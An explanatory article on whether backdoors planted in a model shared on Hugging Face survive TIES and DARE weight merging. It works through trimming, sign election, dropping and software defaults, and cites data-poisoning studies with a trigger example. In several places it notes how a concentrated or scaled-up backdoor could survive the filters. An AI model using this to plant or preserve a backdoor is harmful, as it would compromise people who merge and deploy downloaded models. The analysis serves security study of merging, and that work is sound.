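# Whether backdoors survive the trimming, sign election and random weight dropping of TIES and DARE model merges

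## How do TIES and DARE merge models, and what is a backdoor in a merged model?

Model merging combines several trained neural networks into one by arithmetic on their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The networks are usually copies of one general-purpose base model, each fine-tuned, or trained a little further, on a task such as mathematics, programming or medical questions. The aim is a single model that has all of those skills and needs no more computing resources to run than one of the originals. Merging needs no further training and none of the original training data, so people without large budgets can do it.

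*Arcee's MergeKit* (Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues, 2024) describes an open-source library that people have used to merge thousands of models. A user writes a short configuration file that names the models, the merging method and a few numerical settings, and the library can run the merge on a laptop without a graphics card. The models typically come from Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish a model.

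An attacker can publish a model containing a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. TIES and DARE, two widely used merging methods, discard part of each model's weight changes, often most of them, before combining the rest. They were designed to keep useful skills from interfering with one another, not to screen out attacks. Discarding these changes might also remove a backdoor, depending on how the method chooses which ones to discard.

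### The downloads and their task vectors

Suppose a user wants one assistant for mathematics, code and medical questions. She downloads three models fine-tuned from the same base model, one of which comes from an attacker. She checks that each does its advertised job, then merges them.

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) note in *RogueMerge* that users pick models for their usefulness and mostly cannot verify where they came from. Their example is a Japanese mathematics model merged from community models on Hugging Face, which its builders chose for their Japanese and their mathematical reasoning. In *Merge Hijacking* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the attacker knows the public base model and fully controls one contributed model, but does not know which other models the user will add, how many, or what merging method and settings the user will choose.

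Merging starts with a subtraction. If $\theta_{\text{base}}$ stands for the weights of the base model and $\theta_t$ for those of the model fine-tuned on task $t$, then the task vector of that model is

$$\tau_t = \theta_t - \theta_{\text{base}}.$$

It has one entry per weight, so a model with seven billion weights has a task vector with seven billion entries. Each entry records how far fine-tuning moved that weight and in which direction. The moves are small. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, the paper that introduced DARE, found that they usually stay within 0.002. (They use the term "delta parameters" for the same thing.)

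The simplest merge scales the task vectors and adds them to the base:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \sum_t \lambda_t \tau_t.$$

The person merging the models, not the supplier of the model, sets the merging coefficient $\lambda_t$. Ilharco and colleagues introduced this method as Task Arithmetic, and it filters nothing. It is called the plain weighted sum below, where every filter is compared with it. With $\lambda_t = 1/n$ for $n$ models, it is an ordinary average of their weights.

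### TIES: trim, elect a sign, average what agrees

Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, attribute the damage from plain sums and averages to two kinds of interference. First, fine-tuning slightly changes many weights that hardly matter to the task, and these changes dilute a change that matters to another model. Second, two models may change the same weight in opposite directions, so that the changes cancel. TIES has a step for each problem, then takes an unusual kind of average.

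1. **Trim.** In each task vector, keep the $k$% of entries with the largest absolute size and set the rest to zero. Write $\hat\tau_t$ for the result.
2. **Elect a sign.** At each weight $p$, add up the trimmed entries of all models and take the sign of the total: $\gamma^p = \operatorname{sgn}\left(\sum_t \hat\tau_t^p\right)$. Votes count by size, so one large positive entry can outvote two small negative ones.
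3. **Average the entries that agree.** Let $A^p$ be the set of models whose trimmed entry at $p$ has the elected sign. The merged entry is their mean, $\tau_{m}^p = \frac{1}{|A^p|}\sum_{t \in A^p} \hat\tau_t^p$. Zeros and entries of the losing sign do not count, either in the sum or in the number it is divided by.

The merged model is then $\theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,\tau_m$, with a single coefficient $\lambda$ for the whole.

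The evidence for trimming comes from an experiment with eleven models for language tasks, in which keeping only the largest 20% of entries in each task vector gave about the same performance as keeping all of them. The signs of the largest entries also matter most. When Yadav and colleagues flipped the signs of the largest 20 or 30% of entries with increasing probability, performance fell steadily, while flipping the signs of all the others had little effect. Signs conflicted even between two models, and conflicts became more frequent with each model added.

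For users without test data of their own, Yadav and colleagues recommend $k = 20$ and $\lambda = 1$. They chose these values by searching over $k$ of 10, 20 and 30 and $\lambda$ from 0.8 to 3.0, where $\lambda$ of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 did equally well. The search used those same eleven models, which they had fine-tuned with (IA)³, a method that trains a few added scaling vectors and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. The settings gave mixed results on models with every weight retrained. They beat the plain average by 6.6 points over eight tasks on a small image model, but trailed the plain weighted sum by more than three points on T5-base, a small language model.

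A user with test data will often choose a different $\lambda$. When Yadav and colleagues tuned $\lambda$ for a merge of seven T5-large models, the best value was 1.7 for TIES and 0.5 for the plain weighted sum. These values are on different scales because TIES takes a mean, while the plain sum adds. A $\lambda$ of 1 in TIES corresponds roughly to one divided by the number of models in the plain sum.

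### One merge by hand

In a toy example, three clean models, A, B and C, have only five weights each. Trimming with $k = 40$ keeps the two largest entries of each.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 | Weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task vector A | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Task vector B | −0.4 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Task vector C | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| A after trimming | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
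| B after trimming | −0.4 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C after trimming | 0.3 | 0 | −0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Elected sign | + | + | − | + | none |
| **TIES, λ = 1** | **0.6** | **0.8** | **−0.7** | **0.5** | **0** |
| Plain average | 0.27 | 0.27 | −0.13 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Plain weighted sum, λ = 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.32 | −0.16 | 0.30 | 0.06 |

Weight 1 is the only weight where the trimmed entries have different signs. They sum to 0.9 − 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.8, so TIES elects the positive sign, drops B's −0.4, and averages 0.9 and 0.3 to get 0.6. At weight 2, only B has a nonzero entry after trimming, so its 0.8 goes into the merged model unchanged. A plain average divides by three regardless of how many models contribute, so it gives 0.27 for the same column.

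That difference matters more for the rest of the subject than the discarding does. TIES removes a lot, but what it lets through comes out larger than in an average: two to five times larger at the first four weights here. A change that only one model made, and made strongly, reaches the merged model at full strength. (The last row uses 0.4 because that is the value Yadav and colleagues used for the plain weighted sum when no test data were available.)

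### DARE: drop at random, enlarge the rest

DARE, short for Drop And REscale, ignores both size and sign. For each entry of a task vector it tosses a biased coin that comes up "drop" with probability $p$, the drop rate. Dropped entries become zero. DARE divides the others by $1 - p$:

$$m \sim \text{Bernoulli}(p), \qquad \hat\tau = \frac{(1 - m) \odot \tau}{1 - p},$$

where $m$ is a list of zeros and ones, one per weight, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry.

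On task vector A with $p = 0.5$, one draw might drop weights 2 and 4, giving (1.8, 0, 0.4, 0, 0.1). This drops the second-largest entry, 0.5, but keeps and doubles the almost negligible 0.05. The opposite draw, which keeps only weights 2 and 4, gives (0, −0.2, 0, 1.0, 0). The average of the two draws is the original vector.

DARE keeps each entry with probability $1 - p$ and multiplies the kept entries by $1/(1-p)$, so each entry's expected value does not change. A layer of a network mostly computes weighted sums of its inputs, and the expected values of those sums do not change either. A merge uses only one random draw, but a sum over thousands of entries should still be close to its expected value. An effect that depends on only a few weights may be far from its expected value in that draw.

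The approximation holds up well for ordinary skills. Yu and colleagues compared the internal activations of WizardMath-7B, a mathematics model, before and after dropping 90% of its task vector. The cosine similarity, where 1 means an identical direction, stayed above 0.95 with rescaling but fell to about 0.68 without it. The method needs the weight changes to be small. When they computed a programming model's task vector relative to the wrong base model, one much further away from it, the entries were far larger, and dropping only 10% of them cut the share of a set of programming problems the model solved from 63% to zero.

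DARE prepares each task vector separately for an ordinary merge, such as the plain weighted sum. It has no default drop rate. The rates of 90% and 99% come from single models that Yu and colleagues thinned out without merging them. For the two merged models they released, they used a drop rate of $p = 0.3$ with a merging coefficient of 0.8, and $p = 0.5$ with a coefficient of 0.5. When merging smaller text classifiers, they tried every drop rate from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept whichever did best.

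Later work does not always describe DARE as Yu and colleagues define it, which is to drop values regardless of their size. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) lists its settings as $\lambda = 1$, TIES with the smallest 80% removed, and DARE "pruning the smallest 20%" of values. Removing the smallest values is the trimming step of TIES. A backdoor made of tiny changes would fare quite differently under the two methods, so it matters which one an experiment used.

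### Using DARE and TIES together

People often combine TIES and DARE. *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (2024) distinguishes DARE-Linear, which takes a plain weighted sum after the random dropping, from DARE-TIES. The name DARE-TIES can refer to two different procedures.

Yu and colleagues drop entries first, then run all three TIES steps on task vectors that already contain many zeros. Trimming removes the smallest entries, so it removes the zeros first. Yu and colleagues say TIES gains more from DARE than the plain sum does because trimming then no longer cuts anything useful. That is true only when the drop rate is at least as high as the share to be trimmed. In their merges of 13-billion-weight language models, they kept the largest 50, 70 or 90% of entries, so at a drop rate of 0.5 trimming would remove only zeros. At the recommended TIES setting, which trims 80%,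 and a drop rate of 0.2, trimming would also remove nonzero entries, about 60% of the total.

In the other procedure, random dropping replaces trimming by size. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of language models, explicitly describes its own DARE-TIES this way, with the sign election and the average over agreeing entries unchanged. MergeKit appears to do the same. The table of methods in Arcee's *mergekit* documentation summarises both DARE variants, `dare_linear` and `dare_ties`, as random pruning and rescaling on top of task arithmetic, and lists no trimming by size for either. The table is too brief to prove the order of operations, but it fits replacement better than it fits Yu and colleagues' sequence.

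In the draw above, dropping turned task vector A into (1.8, 0, 0.4, 0, 0.1). If trimming to two entries follows, the sign election receives (1.8, 0, 0.4, 0, 0). If dropping replaces trimming, the 0.1 also takes part. On a real model, this difference is systematic. Rescaling multiplies every surviving entry by the same factor, so it doesn't change their order by size, and trimming still removes the smallest ones if more survive than it keeps. If dropping replaces trimming, a weight change of any size has the same chance, $1 - p$, of reaching the election.

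This filtering doesn't guarantee a better model. Goddard and colleagues merged Meditron-7B, a medical model, with the chat version of Llama 2 and measured general knowledge with the MMLU benchmark. Plain interpolation of the weights scored 48.4, TIES 45.0 and DARE-TIES 41.2, while the chat model alone scored 46.4. This is only one pair of models, and merging two models leaves the filters little interference to remove. Still, it means a user who picks the best-scoring merge will sometimes pick one made without a filter.

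MergeKit also offers two related methods, each of which can run with or without sign election. *MergePrint* (2024) and the LFM2 report both describe one of them, DELLA, as dropping entries at random like DARE, but with a higher probability for small entries than for large ones. DELLA therefore falls between trimming, which selects entries entirely by size, and DARE, which ignores size.

Model Breadcrumbs sets the largest and smallest entries in each layer to zero and keeps the rest. *Merge and Conquer* (2026) describes Breadcrumbs as a deterministic alternative to DARE. The paper used TIES only in combination with DARE or Breadcrumbs.

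### A backdoor in the contributed model and in the merged one

An attacker builds a backdoor by poisoning the training data. In the experiments of Yuan and colleagues, the attacker trains a model on a paraphrase task, judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. This is the carrier task (they call it the surrogate task), which makes the model look useful. In a fifth of the training examples, the attacker inserts a trigger, the rare string "MG", and replaces the correct answer with the word "merging". The trained model handles ordinary sentence pairs properly but answers "merging" whenever "MG" appears.

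A backdoor is measured by its attack success rate, the share of inputs with the trigger on which the model gives the attacker's output. For a merged model, this rate has to be measured on more than the carrier task. Yuan and colleagues merged the paraphrase model with two clean models, one for matching questions to answers and one for detecting hate speech, and inserted the trigger into inputs for all three tasks. If the backdoor worked on every task, the merged model would answer "merging" to a tweet with the trigger as reliably as to a sentence pair, although the attacker never trained on the user's tweets. The attacker also has to preserve the model's ordinary performance, because the user will not choose a model that does its carrier task badly, and she may investigate if the merged model is worse than a clean merge would have been.

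A backdoor's attack success rate can be very different before and after merging, because ordinary backdoors often disappear in a merge.

What the filters act on is easiest to see through one more subtraction. Train the same model twice on the same data, once with the poisoned examples and once without, and subtract the clean weights from the poisoned ones. The difference is the backdoor vector. By simple arithmetic, the attacker's task vector is then a sum:

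$$\underbrace{\theta_{\text{poisoned}} - \theta_{\text{base}}}_{\text{attacker's task vector}} = \underbrace{(\theta_{\text{clean}} - \theta_{\text{base}})}_{\text{carrier task}} + \underbrace{(\theta_{\text{poisoned}} - \theta_{\text{clean}})}_{\text{backdoor vector}}.$$

The person merging has only the total on the left-hand side. TIES trims entries of that total and DARE drops them, but neither method can distinguish the part of an entry that serves the paraphrase task from the part that serves the trigger. The attacker can't separate the two perfectly either, because two training runs differ in more than the poison. Yuan and colleagues thin out their backdoor vector before using it, to remove features that don't help the attack.

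A backdoor vector can be concentrated in a few large weight changes or spread across many small ones. One weight that moves by 0.8 can add as much to a layer's output as sixteen weights that move by 0.05 each, if the inputs to those weights are equal. In the five-weight merge above, TIES kept a lone 0.8 unchanged and trimmed both entries of 0.05.

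## Which backdoor weights survive when small changes are trimmed?

TIES ranks each task vector's entries only against other entries in the same vector. In the five-weight merge above, it kept A's 0.9 and 0.5 because they are A's two largest entries, and it would still keep them if every entry of B were ten times larger. The clean models in a merge therefore cannot cause a backdoored weight to be trimmed, however many there are and however large their changes. Their entries affect the result only later, in the sign election and the average.

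TIES still trims small weight changes when only one model is merged into the base, although there are then no conflicting signs to resolve. *Training-Free Mitigation of Language Reasoning Degradation After Multimodal Instruction Tuning* (2024) describes such a merge, which used MergeKit's TIES to add a single language model to a vision-language base model.

Whether a backdoor change survives trimming depends only on the attacker's own task vector. TIES ranks the weights in that vector by the magnitude of the carrier task's change plus the backdoor's change. A backdoor change of 0.05 can survive because the carrier task moved the same weight by 0.6 in the same direction, and a backdoor change of 0.4 can be trimmed because the carrier task moved that weight by −0.35. Scaling up the whole task vector does not help the attacker at this step, since the ranking stays the same.

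### An idealised calculation for a spread backdoor

Suppose the carrier task changes weight $i$ by $c_i$ and the backdoor changes it by $b_i$, where $c_i$ and $b_i$ are independent Gaussian variables with mean zero and variances $\sigma_c^2$ and $\sigma_b^2$. The attacker's entry $\tau_i = c_i + b_i$ is then also Gaussian, with variance $s^2 = \sigma_c^2 + \sigma_b^2$. Real weight changes are messier than this, so the result is only a baseline.

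Keeping the largest 20% of entries by absolute size means keeping those more than $t = 1.28$ standard deviations from zero. If $z$ is a standard Gaussian variable and $\varphi$ its density, the share of the vector's squared length in those entries is

$$R = \mathbb{E}\left[z^2 \,;\, |z| > t\right] = 2t\,\varphi(t) + P(|z| > t) \approx 0.45 + 0.20 = 0.65.$$

A fifth of the entries hold about 65% of the squared length. To find how much of the backdoor is in there, note that for independent Gaussians the expected backdoor part of an entry is a fixed fraction of the total, $\mathbb{E}[b_i \mid \tau_i] = (\sigma_b^2/s^2)\,\tau_i$. Multiplying the trimmed entry $\hat\tau_i$ by $b_i$ and taking the average gives

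$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\tau_i\, b_i] = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{s^2}\,\mathbb{E}[\hat\tau_i\,\tau_i] = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{s^2}\cdot R\,s^2 = R\,\sigma_b^2.$$

Before trimming, the same average is $\sigma_b^2$, so trimming reduces the projection of the task vector on the backdoor vector, which measures how far the task vector goes in the backdoor's direction, to 65% of its original value. Exchanging $b$ and $c$ shows that the projection on the carrier task also falls to 65%. The size of the backdoor cancels out, so weak and strong backdoors lose the same share.

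Under these assumptions trimming doesn't single out the backdoor at all. It acts like a smaller merging coefficient with some noise added. A user who notices that the carrier task has weakened, and raises $\lambda$ by a factor of $1/0.65 \approx 1.5$ to recover it, recovers the backdoor along with it. (The figure of 65% belongs to the recommended setting. It would be 44% for a merge that keeps a tenth of the entries and 78% for one that keeps three tenths.)

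A 35% loss of projection need not mean a 35% loss of performance. The top-20% test by Yadav and colleagues suggests that useful skills tolerate the loss, though it covered only small (IA)³ updates. When they ran TIES without trimming, the average score fell by 1.5 points on T5-base with every weight retrained, but by only 0.1 on the (IA)³ models. Trimming therefore helps useful skills a little, and the gain depends on the kind of fine-tuning. They warn in an appendix that the effect of $k$ may depend on how the values in the task vector are distributed.

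Backdoors may respond more abruptly. In *Backdoor Vectors*, Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) added backdoor vectors to clean image classifiers at increasing scale, and the attack success rate rose steeply while ordinary accuracy barely changed. Because the curve is so steep, a backdoor that is much stronger than it needs to be could lose a third of its projection with no visible effect, while the same loss could disable a marginal one.

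The merging coefficient usually removes more of a backdoor than trimming does. *BadMerging* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) found that existing backdoor attacks worked on a single image classifier but all fell below 20% success after merging, and attributed the drop to the coefficient. The paper uses 0.3 for both the plain weighted sum and TIES, which it writes as a sum of the filtered task vectors. At that setting, a spread backdoor would keep 30% of its projection in the plain sum and about 20% (0.3 × 0.65) after trimming, before any sign election. So if an ordinary backdoor disappears from a TIES merge, that is weak evidence that trimming removed it.

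### A concentrated backdoor clears the cut

Suppose an attacker's model has a million weights, and the carrier's changes to them have a standard deviation of 1. Two backdoors each have a squared length of 16,000. One moves every weight slightly, with a root-mean-square change of about 0.13. The other moves 1,000 weights by 4 each and leaves the rest alone. Trimming cuts the projection of the spread backdoor to 65%, as before.

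Where the concentrated backdoor adds 4 to a weight, the carrier must shift that weight by about −2.7 or more to bring the total below the cutoff of 1.28. This happens at roughly one weight in 300, so TIES keeps about 997 of the 1,000 backdoored weights. The backdoor retains nearly all of its projection, while the projection of the carrier task, the skill the user wanted, drops to 65%. Trimming therefore makes this backdoor about 50% stronger relative to the carrier task.

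A backdoor whose own changes lie just above the cut can still have many of them trimmed, because the carrier's changes are added to them. If the backdoor moves each chosen weight by 1.5, the total exceeds the cut of 1.28 at only about 59% of those weights. An attacker would need a margin of two or three standard deviations for nearly all of the weights to pass, and one way to get it is to concentrate the backdoor deliberately.

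The independence assumption also leaves out a case in which trimming works very well. If the backdoor sits on weights that the carrier task barely changes, and each backdoor change is smaller than the cutoff, TIES sets the whole backdoor to zero because no carrier change lifts those weights into the top 20%. The calculation above excludes this case by giving the carrier the same scale at every weight, which no real fine-tuning run does.

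### Whole-model and per-tensor cuts

A network stores its weights in separate arrays called tensors, several to a layer, and fine-tuning changes some tensors much more than others. Which weights survive trimming therefore depends on whether "the largest 20%" is taken from the whole model or from each tensor.

The algorithm of Yadav and colleagues ranks all the entries of a task vector together. FusionBench, a third-party library that implements it, does the same by joining all the tensors of each model into one long vector before trimming. But its configuration template sets the threshold to 0.5, so a user who doesn't change it keeps half of the entries. A spread backdoor would then keep about 93% of its projection.

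Other software makes the cut differently. Hugging Face's *Model merge*, a documentation page for the fine-tuning library PEFT, describes a pruning function that takes a single tensor and a "density", the fraction of that tensor's values to preserve. MergeKit probably works tensor by tensor too. According to Arcee, it saves memory by loading tensors only when it needs them, which would make it awkward to rank billions of entries against one another. But this is an inference, because Arcee's description doesn't specify whether the cut is made per tensor.

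Suppose a model has two tensors with equal numbers of weights and Gaussian changes, and the typical change in one is 0.3 times that in the other. A whole-model cut that keeps the largest 20% of changes retains about 40% of the entries in the tensor with larger changes and fewer than 0.5% of those in the other.

| Location of the spread backdoor | Projection left by a whole-model cut | Projection left by a per-tensor cut |
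|---|---|---|
| Loud tensor | 87% | 65% |
| Quiet tensor | 5% | 65% |

At the same 20% setting, a backdoor in the tensor with small changes almost disappears under the published algorithm but survives as well as any useful skill under a per-tensor version. Trimming each tensor separately protects small changes in parts of the network that changed little overall, whether those changes are useful or malicious. Two experiments that both report "TIES, $k = 20$" may therefore have tested different filters.

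### Changes made with LoRA

Many contributors fine-tune with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weight matrix alone and trains two thin matrices $B$ and $A$ whose product is the change, $\Delta W = BA$. With rank $r$, each entry of the expanded change is a sum of $r$ products:

$$\Delta W_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{r} B_{ik} A_{kj}.$$

A product of two Gaussian numbers is often tiny and occasionally very large, so at low rank the expanded matrix has more extreme entries than a Gaussian one. If all the entries of $A$ and $B$ are independent Gaussians of equal variance, the largest fifth of the entries of $\Delta W$ account for 85% of its squared length at rank 1, 78% at rank 2 and 69% at rank 8, approaching 65% as the rank grows. Expansion alone therefore leaves a rank-8 update close to the idealised Gaussian case. Trained matrices aren't random, however, and if one direction in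 the update dominates the others, the share moves towards the rank-1 figure.

This only holds if the software multiplies out $BA$ before trimming. Hugging Face describes its functions as merging LoRA adapters, which consist of the thin matrices $A$ and $B$. If a tool trims these separately, removing one entry from $A$ alters a whole column of $\Delta W$. Under the same Gaussian assumptions, keeping 20% of each matrix leaves a projection on the original change of about 0.65 × 0.65, or 42%.

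### Measured sizes of backdoor weights

No published study appears to have measured where backdoor changes rank by size within the attacker's own task vector, though that ranking determines which ones trimming removes.

The closest measurement is by Pawlak and colleagues, who report the Hoyer sparsity of backdoor vectors in CLIP, a model that matches images with text descriptions. For a vector $x$ with $d$ entries,

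$$H(x) = \frac{\sqrt{d} - \sum_i |x_i| \,/ \sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2}}{\sqrt{d} - 1}.$$

It is 0 when all entries have the same absolute size and 1 when only one entry is nonzero. A long vector drawn from a Gaussian distribution scores about 0.20. One drawn from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, scores about 0.29.

| Vector | Hoyer sparsity across three image datasets |
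|---|---|
| Clean task vectors | 0.319 to 0.327 |
| Ordinary backdoor vectors, two kinds of attack | 0.324 to 0.333 |
| Deliberately sparsified backdoor vectors | 0.525 to 0.548 |

On each dataset, the ordinary backdoor vectors are sparser than the clean task vectors by less than 0.01, so backdoors from standard training are not naturally more concentrated than useful skills, at least in these models. This fits the idealised calculation, which treats the two equally, but its figure of 65% looks too low. A Laplace vector would keep 78% of its squared length after trimming, and a vector of products of two Gaussians, whose sparsity is about 0.36, would keep 85%. The measured sparsities lie between those of these two vectors, so around 80% is a reasonable guess for these models. Some of the sparsity may come from differences of scale between tensors, and if so, a per-tensor cut would retain less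 than that.

It is less clear how much of the measured vector is the backdoor. Pawlak and colleagues also compared clean models fine-tuned on the same dataset, and found cosine similarities of only 0.54 to 0.56 between their task vectors. Two vectors of equal length with that similarity differ by a vector about 95% as long as either of them. If the poisoned model and the clean model subtracted from it come from training runs that differ this much, a large part of the "backdoor vector" is ordinary variation between runs, and we should expect its sparsity to resemble that of a task vector. The changes that make the trigger work could be a small and much more concentrated part of the total, or a more diffuse one, and the sparsity figure can't distinguish these cases.

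The sparsity score also doesn't show which weights have the largest changes. A backdoor vector with a sparsity of 0.33 could have its largest changes at weights where the carrier task also made large changes in the same direction, and survive trimming almost intact. Another vector with the same score could have them where the carrier task changed the weights in the opposite direction, and lose most of them to trimming.

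## Who wins the sign election at a backdoored weight?

After trimming, the attacker's entry at a weight meets the entries of the other models for the first time. If $a$ is the attacker's trimmed entry and $S$ is the sum of everyone else's, the sign that TIES elects is

$$\gamma = \operatorname{sgn}(a + S).$$

The attacker's sign wins if $S$ has the same sign or if $|a| > |S|$. Yadav, Tam and Choshen's TIES slides, *Resolving Interference When Merging Models*, compare merging to a vote in which models may disagree or abstain. An entry trimmed to zero is an abstention.

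Suppose the attacker's entry is 0.9 and three clean models have −0.3, −0.2 and −0.1 at the same weight. The total is 0.3, so TIES elects the positive sign even though three of the four entries are negative. It then discards the three clean entries and averages only the attacker's, which gives 0.9. A plain average of all four would give 0.3/4 = 0.075, a twelfth of that.

To win the sign election at a weight, an attacker's entry only has to outweigh the net sum of the clean entries against it. Clean entries of −0.8 and +0.7 sum to −0.1, so an attacker's entry of 0.2 makes the total positive and wins, although the −0.8 is four times as large. TIES then averages 0.2 and 0.7, which moves the merged weight by 0.45 in the backdoor's direction, further than the attacker's own model moved it.

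Scaling up the attacker's whole task vector makes no difference to trimming, but it helps the attacker in the sign election because doubling every entry doubles the attacker's vote at every weight.

### How much of a winning entry reaches the merged model

TIES averages only the entries that match the elected sign, so the attacker's change isn't diluted at weights where every other model has a zero. In the five-weight merge, B's 0.8 was kept in full for this reason.

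Where the attacker's entry survives trimming, it is often the only one that does. Suppose four models each keep 20% of their entries, and the positions of the kept entries are independent. At a weight where the attacker's entry survived, the other three are all zero with probability $0.8^3 \approx 0.51$. So at about half of these weights, the merged model gets the attacker's full change, while a plain average would give it a quarter of it.

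The other half can be worked out too. Assume that kept entries in all four models have the same distribution of sizes and that their signs are random. If $m$ other models have a nonzero entry at the weight, the attacker's entry is one of $m + 1$ with equal chances in the election and the average. The shares in the average always add up to one, so the attacker's expected share is $1/(m+1)$, counting a lost election as a share of zero. Averaging over $m$, for $n$ models that each keep a fraction $q$ of their entries, gives

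$$\mathbb{E}[\text{share}] = \frac{1 - (1-q)^n}{nq}.$$

| Entries each of four models keeps | Chance that the other three are all zero | Attacker's expected share |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73% | 86% |
| 20% | 51% | 74% |
| 30% | 34% | 63% |
| 50% | 13% | 47% |
| 70% | 3% | 35% |
| 100% | 0% | 25% |

Heavier trimming removes more of the attacker's entries, but also more of the other models' entries that would dilute or outvote the attacker's remaining ones. In the idealised calculation at the 20% setting, the spread backdoor keeps 65% of its original projection after trimming and about half after the election and average. A plain average of four models leaves a quarter. The gap widens with more models, and with eight the expected share at the 20% setting is 52%, against 12.5% in a plain average.

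TIES treats every useful skill in the merge the same way, so it doesn't favour the backdoor over the carrier task. But it may let a backdoor work that would be too weak at a quarter of its strength. Zhang and colleagues found that one existing attack, LoBAM, succeeded more often under TIES than under the plain weighted sum.

### Do large changes fall on the same weights?

The 51% figure assumes that the positions of one model's largest changes are independent of another's, which probably overstates the attacker's advantage. Suppose all four models share the pattern of the earlier two-tensor example, where a whole-model cut kept about 40% of the entries in the loud tensor and almost none in the quiet one. Nearly all of the attacker's surviving entries are then in the loud tensor, where the other three models are all zero with probability $0.6^3 \approx 0.22$. The attacker's expected share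 falls from 74% to 54%, still more than twice its share in a plain average. Trimming each tensor separately removes this clustering between tensors, but large changes may also cluster within a tensor.

The choice of tasks also matters. NVIDIA's *An Introduction to Model Merging for LLMs* compares a weight matrix to a sports field on which summarisation changes one area, mathematics another, and summarisation in French an area overlapping the first. NVIDIA calls this illustration oversimplified, but it suggests that if an attacker's carrier task resembles one of the user's other tasks, the weights it changes are more likely to be changed by the other models too.

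Some evidence suggests that overlap is far from complete. *Localizing Task Information for Improved Model Merging and Compression* (2024) built a mask for each task marking the weights that matter to it. Comparing the masks showed that some weights mattered to exactly one task, which the paper calls "selfish", and others to none. The masks came from a data-driven procedure rather than a cut by size, so these results can't simply replace the 51%. The paper also found that eliminating both kinds of weights improved merges, including TIES merges. A backdoored weight that no clean model changed much could well count as selfish, but the paper aimed to improve accuracy, not security.

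Zhang and colleagues report an average cosine similarity of −0.01 between backdoor vectors and clean task vectors in language models. This supports the assumption of random signs, since a consistently opposed backdoor would give a clearly negative value. It doesn't show that the vectors have their largest entries at different weights, because two vectors with their largest entries at the same weights can still have a cosine of zero if their signs agree half the time.

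### What happens when the backdoor loses

When the clean entries outweigh an attacker's entry of the opposite sign, TIES removes the backdoor change completely. Suppose the attacker has 0.4 and two clean models have −0.3 each. The total is −0.2, so the elected sign is negative and the merged entry is −0.3, the same as without the attacker. A plain weighted sum would keep the 0.4, which cancels part of the clean models' change.

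The attacker loses the sign election more often when its entries are small. If four models each keep 20% of their entries, with independent positions and random signs, at least one other model has a nonzero entry at 49% of the attacker's surviving weights. The sum of the other models' entries has the opposite sign to the attacker's at half of those weights, so the election can remove at most about 24% of the attacker's surviving entries. It removes that many only if the attacker's entries are tiny compared with the others. The loss is about 12% if the entries are of similar size, and about 1% for the concentrated backdoor of the previous section, which adds four standard deviations to each chosen weight.

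If each entry has an independent 12% chance of being lost, a backdoor whose effect is spread evenly over a thousand entries loses between 10 and 14% of that effect in nearly every merge. It would still work if it needed only half its strength. A backdoor that rests on ten entries would lose three or more of them in about one merge in nine. The losses may not be random, though. A clean task that relies on the same few neurons as the trigger, in the opposite direction, could knock out the entries that matter most.

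No published study appears to have counted how many of a backdoor's entries lose the sign election in a real merge, or to have removed a growing share of them to see when the attack fails. The nearest evidence is the sign-flipping test by Yadav and colleagues, in which useful skills declined steadily, but flipping an entry is harsher than deleting it. Pawlak and colleagues measured a steep response, so a backdoor near its threshold might fail after losing a share of its entries that a useful skill could lose and still work.

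### Voting by sum and voting by count

Some software can also elect the sign by a true head count. Hugging Face's *merge utils* (2024), the merging code of its PEFT library, has two ways to choose the majority sign. The default, "total", adds up the entries, as the published algorithm does. The alternative, "frequency", adds up only their signs, so each nonzero entry has one vote. PaddleNLP, a toolkit for language models, offers the same choice between "sum" (the default) and "count" in its merging tool, according to its *PaddlePaddle Large Model Suite Model Fusion Documentation*.

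Electing the sign by counting entries instead of summing them reverses the result in the example at the start of this section. Three of the four entries are negative, so the negative sign is elected, and the merged entry is the mean of −0.3, −0.2 and −0.1, which is −0.2. The attacker's 0.9 is discarded, and an entry of 9 would be too, because the size of the backdoor change no longer affects the election.

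At the recommended trimming, though, electing signs by count removes less of the backdoor than this example suggests. Most of the attacker's surviving entries face at most one opposing entry, and one against one is a tie, which Hugging Face's code resolves to the positive sign. Under the same assumptions as before, the attacker loses about 12% of its surviving entries, whatever their size. A concentrated backdoor loses far more this way than the 1% it loses to a vote by sum, but it still keeps 88% of those entries. For a backdoor whose entries are already no larger than the clean ones, switching to a count changes almost nothing.

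Because of the rule for ties, the attacker loses only about 2.5% of its positive entries but 22% of its negative ones. If most of a backdoor's important changes were positive, electing signs by count would remove little of it.

### Weights and normalisation in the software

The published algorithm has no separate coefficient for each model, but most merging software lets the user set one. Hugging Face's code elects the sign before applying these coefficients, so giving a distrusted contributor a coefficient of 0.1 and the others 1 doesn't reduce that contributor's vote. In the example, the attacker's 0.9 still wins, the three clean entries still disappear, and the merged entry is 0.09. If the code applied the coefficients first, the attacker would lose the vote with 0.09 against 0.6. In this implementation, a low coefficient therefore shrinks the backdoor but still lets the attacker erase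 clean changes.

Whether an unopposed backdoor entry is diluted depends on the normalisation. Hugging Face divides the weighted sum by the number of agreeing entries, which reproduces the published mean if every model has a merge weight of 1. If the merge weights add up to one, as in an ordinary average, an unopposed entry is scaled down by its model's merge weight. FusionBench combines the agreeing entries by "sum" (the default), "mean" or "max". All three give the same result where only the attacker has an entry, so only the scaling factor, 0.5 by default, changes its size.

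| Merge of four models, unopposed backdoor entry of 0.9 | Change in the merged model |
|---|---|
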